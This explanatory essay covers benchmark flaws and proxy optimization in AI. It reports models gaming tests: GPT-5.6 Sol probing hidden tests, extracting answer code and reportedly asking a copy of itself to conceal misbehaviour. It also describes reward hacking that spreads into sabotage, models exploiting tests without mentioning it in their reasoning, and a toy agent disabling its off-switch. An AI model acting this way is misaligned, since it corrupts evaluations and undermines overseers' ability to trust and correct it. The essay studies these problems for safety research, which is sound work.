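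OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description left open. One test, for example, required a particular function name, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description did not mention. One description mentioned only one bug, but the original programmer had fixed three at once and written tests for all three.

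These faults exist because the original programmers wrote their tests to check one particular repair, not to grade other people's. Pressure on the benchmark didn't cause them, so they aren't examples of Campbell's law or Goodhart's. But the faults mattered more as models' scores rose. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set, so a model that could not pass any of them would score at most about 84%. The benchmark can still separate a model that solves 30% of the problems from one that solves 50%, but it is of little use for comparing two models near 80%.

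The auditors also found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. OpenAI first noticed this when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the later software version that introduced the option. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce original repairs or the exact wording of problem descriptions for some tasks. Google's model recited one repair when given only the problem's ID number.

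Unlike the faulty tests, this problem developed after people had written the tests, but it doesn't require cheating either. The projects are public, and developers train models on public code. A model trained on the original repair can supply the function name that a faulty test requires, while an equally good model that wasn't trained on it fails. As scores get closer to the limit, the benchmark increasingly ranks models by what was in their training data.

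OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The top score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and engineers identified 249, with five engineers reviewing each task.

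Some of these faults make a task too easy, because the tests check so little that an incomplete repair passes. For 9.4% of the tasks, this was the fault the engineers chose most often. That leaves about 25% of the benchmark with faults that probably make passing harder or misdirect the model. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, so it must have passed some of these too, either by guessing what the tests required or by having seen the original repair. OpenAI had also found some contamination in this benchmark, though much less than in the older one.

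OpenAI also competes on these benchmarks, so it was not a neutral judge of which ones to drop. But it published evidence against its own model, and anyone can look up the test with the missing function name.

### Eleven hours or more than 270

When a model exploits a test, the result can depend almost entirely on how the evaluator counts the attempt. METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of software task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by giving the model tasks of different lengths, measured by how long skilled people take to do them.

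METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. It defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model used its intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR did not publish a figure for the rate of cheating, but it did calculate the time horizon in three ways:

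| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

An invented example shows why the choice matters so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at very long tasks, solving four honestly, cheating on four and failing two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator drops those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so the first rule puts it below the length of these tasks and the other two put it above. METR's suite contains few tasks this long, so estimating the horizon requires extending the curve well beyond the data.

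Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the lowest figure with the result for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic. The lowest figure comes from METR's standard method, which counts cheating attempts as failures. That is a sensible rule for discouraging cheating, but it may understate the model's ability, because the model may have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating. Any cheating that METR missed raises the figure. Leaving out the cheating attempts doesn't solve the problem, because a model may well cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest, which would make the remaining set too easy.

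METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. An evaluator who had only the time horizon could not have reached that conclusion.

### When cheating spreads

For a language model, the damage that Campbell's second law predicts could mean learning to behave badly in general. Anthropic tested this possibility in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. The study examined *reward hacking*, getting a high reward by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task.

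*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes how the Anthropic researchers ran their experiment. They told a model about ways to fool the tests, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents that described them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks where those tricks worked, and evaluated it on tasks unrelated to programming. Models that had learned to exploit the tests also behaved worse on the unrelated tasks, for example by sabotaging safety research or helping people with harmful aims. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task *emergent misalignment*.

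Outsiders can't repeat that experiment exactly, because Anthropic does not release its models or its training tasks. Golechha and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute rebuilt it with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. In one version, they described the tricks and asked the models not to use them, but every model learned to use them in most settings. The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the version with invented documents, one model misbehaved in an average of 12.8% of cases across six tests. Most of that came from a single test, in which it framed a colleague for breaking financial rules 65% of the time. A second run with the same model gave 39%. In the version with written hints, the largest model showed hardly any increase.

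In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests that an honest solution would fail. They averaged ten measures of misbehaviour into a score from 0 to 1. Models that learned to exploit the tests scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly worse than models that did not. When the researchers trained the same model on the same tasks with the loopholes closed, its misbehaviour did not increase, so the damage came from exploiting the tests and not from reinforcement learning in general.

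Changing the instructions prevented most of the wider misbehaviour. Anthropic's researchers had found that telling a model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable did the most to stop misbehaviour from spreading, a method they called *inoculation prompting*. Jose and Stastny used similar wording, including "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Their models still exploited the tests, but had misbehaviour scores very similar to those of models that had never learned to exploit them.

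The usual explanation is that the sentence changes what the model practises. Without it, every successful exploit is also an example of breaking the rules to get ahead, and training strengthens both the exploit and the rule-breaking, whereas with it the same exploit is an example of following instructions. Similarly, if a school told teachers that correcting the answer sheets was part of an exercise, the test results would be just as worthless, but the teachers would not have practised deceiving anyone. The method therefore separates Campbell's two laws, because it protects the activity but leaves the indicator corrupt.

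Not all the evidence supports the method. In the British replication, an instruction that encouraged exploiting the tests led to the highest average rate of misbehaviour. Golechha and colleagues later agreed with a commenter that the rates were too low and the uncertainty too wide to conclude much from this result.

Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's view of cheating by first training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But once it had learned to exploit the tests, its misbehaviour score was between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without the documents. The documents may have strengthened an association the model had already learned between reward hacking and bad behaviour.

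These experiments give limited support to Campbell's second law. They show that a scorer with loopholes can damage a model's behaviour well beyond the task it scores. But the researchers pointed out the loopholes or deliberately left them easy to exploit, and the same procedure damaged some models far more than others.

### A model with nothing to gain

A model has no salary or reputation at stake, but its score can still become misleading during training. The only condition from Campbell's cases that this requires is an easier way to raise the score than doing the work.

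Suppose a model attempts an honest solution 95% of the time and passes with 30% of those attempts. The other 5% of the time it uses a trick that always passes. The average reward is 0.335, so the trick has an advantage of +0.665, while an honest attempt has an average advantage of −0.035. Training therefore makes the trick more likely, even if the model has no intent to cheat. This pressure is greatest when honest attempts are least likely to pass, and it disappears if they always pass, because both advantages are then zero.

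This pressure also ends by itself. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, once nearly every attempt used a trick, all attempts got the same reward and the model stopped changing. The misbehaviour score for the models trained on documents then stayed level.

"Corruption" fairly describes what happens to the score, and to the behaviour of some models, but it is misleading if it suggests that the model was honest at first and then gave in to temptation. Unlike a model in training, a finished model gets no reward for passing an evaluation, so when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks, it was probably carrying over habits from training. METR thinks the wording of the instructions also affects how often a model cheats. METR observed the model reasoning about the test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which it tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. These behaviours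 are closer to the adversarial failures that Gao and colleagues had thought their own models too weak to produce.

If a model's written reasoning contains a plan to fool the test, that is good evidence of how the model passed. But the absence of such a plan doesn't show that the model passed honestly. Golechha and colleagues found models that worked on the problem in the ordinary way in their written reasoning, then exploited the test without having mentioned it. This happened more often under a strong KL penalty. The model that praised reward hacking in every interview still became worse after practising it, so its stated opinions did not predict the effect of training.

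### Hidden tests and outside evaluators

Campbell's remedies all have equivalents here. The most obvious is hiding the test, which helps only if it stays hidden from both the developer and the model. SWE-bench Verified hid its tests from the model during each attempt, but anyone could read them online. METR kept its tests private, but GPT-5.6 Sol tried to find them. Chatbot Arena uses new questions from visitors, which nobody can know in advance, but Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

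Secrecy also makes a faulty test harder to find. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks posed by evaluators, including Chatbot Arena, that hide some or all of their methods. OpenAI's engineers could find the faults in the two programming benchmarks because they could read the tests. If the owner alone could read them, a developer whose correct programs kept failing would have to take the owner's word that the programs were wrong. A partial solution is to show the tests to independent reviewers who agree not to share them.

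Outside evaluators need access that the developer controls. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information.

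An outsider who reproduces a score also doesn't necessarily check whether the tests behind it are sound. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reproduced OpenAI's reported score for GPT-5.4. That confirmed that the score was not invented, but if the tests were faulty, both groups would get the same wrong result.

Using several scorers, the remedy Campbell trusted least, helps less if one trick can satisfy all of them. A model that can interfere with the environment where tests run may fool two sets of tests at once. It would be harder to fool both a set of tests and a person reading the code. The SWE-bench Pro audit shows the benefit of using different kinds of reviewer, since the engineers noticed about twice as often as the agents did that a test checked too little.

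Closing the loopholes worked well in Jose and Stastny's experiment, but they knew where the loopholes were because they had made them. In a large collection of real tasks, somebody has to find them first, and a model's written reasoning is one of the few places to look. It helps only if developers don't make it a target. If they penalize a model for writing about cheating, it may learn to cheat without writing about it. METR therefore approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, and even found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was so easy to see. It wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour.

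## A formal model of what happens to everything the proxy leaves out

Closing the loopholes in a scorer doesn't help if the scorer leaves out something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem mathematically. The model combines a faulty proxy, as in Goodhart's and Campbell's cases, with variables that compete for the same resources, as in Bateson's city. Nobody in the model cheats, and the proxy perfectly measures the things it counts.

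### The set-up

A person values *L* attributes of the world and has a robot that can change them. Her true objective, *U*, and a cost function, *C*, both rise when any attribute rises and the others stay the same. Only states where *C* is zero or less are possible, and each attribute has a minimum value. The person can't write down everything she values, so she gives the robot a proxy that counts only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The robot then changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as it can go.

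Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but their proxy counts only revenue and engagement. True value is the sum of all four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. A balanced site would score 5 on each, for a total of 20. The site that maximizes the proxy scores about 7.1 each on revenue and engagement and 0 on the other two, for a total of about 14. True value eventually fell below its starting level whichever pair of attributes the designers counted.

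The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes language model training in similar terms. Developers compress complicated human intentions into an evaluator with far fewer dimensions, then optimize the model against it.

### Why the omitted attributes fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its floor in that state. Suppose well-being were still above its floor on the finished website. The robot could lower it slightly and use the attention this frees to raise revenue. That would raise the proxy, so the website can't be in its final state.

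The exchange may still be a good one, if the extra revenue is worth more than the lost well-being. To compare the two, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell defined the *sensitivity* of attribute *i* as

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

which is roughly the value gained by spending one more unit of resources on it. Sensitivity usually falls as an attribute grows, so a trade that helps at first can later do harm.

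A smaller example shows how true value can rise and then fall as the robot increases the proxy. Two attributes, *a* and *b*, share 10 units of a resource, so *a* + *b* = 10. True value is √*a* + √*b*, the proxy is *a*, and the robot starts at *a* = 2.

| *a* (the proxy) | *b* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The first unit moved from *b* to *a* adds 0.14 to true value, but the last subtracts 0.84. The robot makes both moves because each adds 1 to the proxy. True value peaks at *a* = 5, where the two sensitivities are equal, and falls below its starting level once *a* passes 8.

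The argument assumes that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar result to AI, the 1991 finding by the economists Holmström and Milgrom that people shift their effort towards the tasks their employer can measure. But *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) points out that effort on one task can also reduce the effort another requires. A haulage firm that counts only deliveries will still protect some of its drivers' sleep, because exhausted drivers deliver less.

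### When the harm has no limit

In the example with *a* and *b*, the loss stops at 3.16 because *b* can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. It requires that, for any level of value, the feasible states worth at least that much form a *compact* set. Loosely, this means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will eventually reach a state that is either infeasible or worth less than the chosen level. If this holds, maximizing an incomplete proxy will push true value down to any chosen level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. Without compactness, the guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

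(The website doesn't quite meet the theorem's assumptions. In its formula, negative diversity would use up attention too, so the robot stops at zero and the total stays at 14.)

The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses an example that shows both the force of the theorem and its weakness. True value is happiness *x* plus beauty *y*, the proxy is *x*, and the limit is

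$$2^x+2^y\le 20$$

If neither happiness (*x*) nor beauty (*y*) can fall below zero, the robot ends at *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0. If beauty could fall to −100, the robot would push it there to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and true value would be about −96.

If the floor is zero and the robot starts at *x* = *y* = 2, however, true value rises from 4 to 4.25, so maximizing the proxy does some good. The theorem applies only if the floor is low, and Neth points out that it may not be. He also objects that compactness rules out any true objective with a worst possible level, although a proxy can plainly do harm under such an objective.

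Neth proposes a simpler condition, which he calls *Actual Balance*. It holds when some omitted attribute starts above its floor and every possible state in which that attribute is at its floor is worse than the start. Maximizing the proxy must then end in a loss, because the robot drives every omitted attribute to its floor. The example with *a* and *b* satisfies this condition, since *b* starts at 8 and no state with *b* = 0 is worth more than 3.16. The condition needs only a ranking of states from better to worse, not an exact value for each. It guarantees a smaller loss than the original theorem does, but it applies to far more cases. Neither result shows how soon the decline will start.

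### Limiting the robot or changing the proxy

One remedy in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" is to make the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true value. At *a* = 2 and *b* = 8, the robot couldn't increase *a*, because all 10 units are in use. If it started at *a* = 1 and *b* = 6, it could put the 3 spare units into *a* and raise true value from 3.45 to 4.45.

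The person can also update the proxy at regular intervals, each time looking at the current state and having the robot count the attributes with the highest sensitivity. In the example, the robot would count *a* until *a* was close to 5, and then she would switch it off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this improves true value as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for her to react. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, since it could destroy a lot of *b* for a tiny gain in *a*.

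Combining these remedies leads to the best possible state when there are diminishing returns and rising costs. At each step, the robot counts only the most and the least sensitive attributes and holds the rest constant. Suppose three attributes share 12 units, divided 1, 4 and 7, and true value is again the sum of the square roots. The robot leaves the 4 alone and trades between the other two until they are also 4, which raises true value from 5.65 to 6, the maximum.

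Neth doubts that anyone could carry this out. To choose the attributes, the person has to measure how much each one matters in the current state, and if she could do that she would hardly need a proxy. He suggests a more modest rule, which is to stop when things are getting worse, look for a better proxy and start again. This requires her to know only whether true value is rising or falling. Following the rule may never lead to the best state, and it relies on the AI system letting people switch it off.

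### Counting everything in the wrong proportions

A proxy can fail even if it leaves nothing out. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied proxies that rise with every attribute people value but weigh them differently. In the example with *a* and *b*, the proxy 2√*a* + √*b* counts both attributes but gives *a* twice its proper weight. The robot stops at *a* = 8, where true value is 4.24, the same as at the start. The proxy 2*a* + *b* also counts both, but without diminishing returns, so the robot goes all the way to *a* = 10, as if the proxy had ignored *b*.

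Cross and colleagues studied the states in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. They proved that when the possible states are bounded, each of these states, even the one people like least, has a proxy that counts every attribute and leads the robot there. They didn't show that training is likely to produce such a proxy. Still, counting every attribute isn't enough, because the proxy also has to make roughly the right trade-offs between them.

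Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to be safe for a very capable agent to pursue. They derived a minimum, which they think could be millions or billions of terabytes in practice. It grows as safe outcomes become rarer and as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring about.

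That figure depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe, that the agent must end in a safe one at least half the time, and that it could bring about any given outcome with a probability of one in a million. The formula then gives about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. This is only a lower bound, and nobody knows the real inputs. The basic version also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about the others, although Marklund and colleagues argue that relaxing this assumption wouldn't help much.

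They also proved what they call "Goldilocks' Law". Under a mild condition, even a little information is enough for some proxy to improve on the starting point, if the designer limits how hard the agent optimizes. In the table above, this corresponds to stopping somewhere between *a* = 2 and *a* = 8.

### A complete objective with no slack

If the proxy were exactly √*a* + √*b*, the robot would stop at *a* = *b* = 5 and the failure in this model would disappear, but all 10 units would still be in use. The best state always uses everything available, because true value rises with every attribute and unused resources are, by assumption, worth nothing.

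Suppose the limit then falls from 10 to 8, and nobody can reduce *a* or *b* quickly. No possible state is left, as happened to the city full of housing when the drought and the flood arrived. The robot had a perfect measure of what people wanted that year, but the model doesn't include the years after it.

To add it, let *p* be the chance that the limit falls before the second year, and suppose that an arrangement that no longer fits is worth nothing. With 5 units each, the expected total over two years is 4.47 + 4.47(1 − *p*). With 4 units each and 2 to spare, the total is 8 whether or not the limit falls. If *p* is more than about 21%, the second arrangement has the higher expected total, so maximizing over both years leads to slack without any further instruction.

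This suggests that we can fit Bateson's argument into the model by treating slack as one more attribute that people value. Slack then competes with *a* and *b* for the same 10 units, and if the proxy omits it, the robot will reduce it to its minimum of zero. On this reading, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell supplied the argument missing from Bateson's remark about maximizing single variables. Marklund and colleagues describe a case that fits, in which a coding agent runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent relaxes the safety thresholds that trigger them, which lowers the outage count but removes the grid's safety margin.

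### Penalizing the loss of options

An objective can include slack only if someone can measure it. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a way to measure it without knowing what people will want later. The method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalizes it for changing its ability to pursue them.

For each extra goal *i*, let *Q_i(s, a)* be the total reward the agent could expect if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible (rewards further in the future count for less). Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's ordinary reward *R* becomes

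$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are three extra goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and that pushing a crate into a corner reduces two of them to 4. The changes add up to 12 out of 30, so with λ = 0.67 the push costs the agent about 0.27.

The penalty applies to increases as well as decreases. An agent that expects people to switch it off could gain options by stopping them, and a penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage that.

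Turner and colleagues tested the method on small grids. In one test, the agent had to reach a goal, and the direct path pushed a crate irretrievably into a corner. An ordinary agent took that path. An agent with the penalty left the crate retrievable and still reached the goal, although nobody had told it that the crate mattered. Its extra goals were random, each assigning a number between 0 and 1 to every state of the grid. A crate stuck in a corner rules out every state in which it is elsewhere, and some of those states score highly under almost any random goal. They normally used 30 such goals, but found that five were enough.

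The method has several weaknesses, most of which they reported themselves:

- The simplest version compares only the next step, so it misses delayed effects. It disabled its own off-switch, because one step earlier the loss of options from shutdown still looked small. A version that planned nine steps ahead left the switch alone, but it needed a perfect model of the grid.
- The results depend on what the agent compares its actions with. When the comparison was with a world in which it had never acted, it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back to be destroyed.
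- With λ above 1, the agent never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the test and with it every other option.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) sets λ by adjusting it while the system runs, to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

### Whether this answers Bateson

Attainable utility preservation measures flexibility numerically, which Bateson never did, and uses random goals to represent needs that nobody has foreseen. Because the formula divides the change by what the agent could still achieve, the same loss is penalized more when few options remain, much as each new commitment in Bateson's fractionating budget takes a share of what is left. Turner and colleagues designed the method so that people could correct the agent's objective later. That is close to Bateson's idea of a healthy civilization, in which even the most basic features can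 slowly change.

And since Bateson valued flexibility only for the sake of something else, a sufficiently complete objective should already include its value.

The extra goals represent changes in what people want, whereas Bateson worried about changes in what the environment allows. The agent calculates its options from its current model of the world, so if that model contains no drought, the penalty doesn't account for one. The two kinds of flexibility often go together, since a city that could still choose parks or industry also has more room to adapt when water runs short, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

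Comparing every action with doing nothing causes another difficulty, because in Bateson's view somebody has to defend unused slack. An agent that does nothing while people build on the flood plain incurs no penalty. If it stopped them, it would incur a penalty for changing what it could achieve.

Rewarding flexibility directly could also backfire. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how a small reward for something useful can lead an agent to abandon the goal it was meant to serve. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 100 each time it reaches a goal, and each trip takes 50 steps, so it averages 2 per step. If its designer also gives it a reward of 5 per step for keeping a useful tool ready, it will keep the tool ready forever and never reach the goal. Attainable utility preservation avoids this particular mistake because it doesn't reward the agent for gaining options.

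Neth notes that the true objective in these models can be as complicated as one likes. A defender of the single mechanism can therefore describe any disaster, after the event, as something the proxy left out, which risks settling the question by definition. That description may be correct, but it doesn't help a planner who has to decide today how much land to leave empty. If she can estimate the chance of a drought, she can use the two-year calculation to choose how much slack to keep. If she can't, she has no complete objective to maximize, but she can still follow Bateson's advice to keep variables away from their limits.
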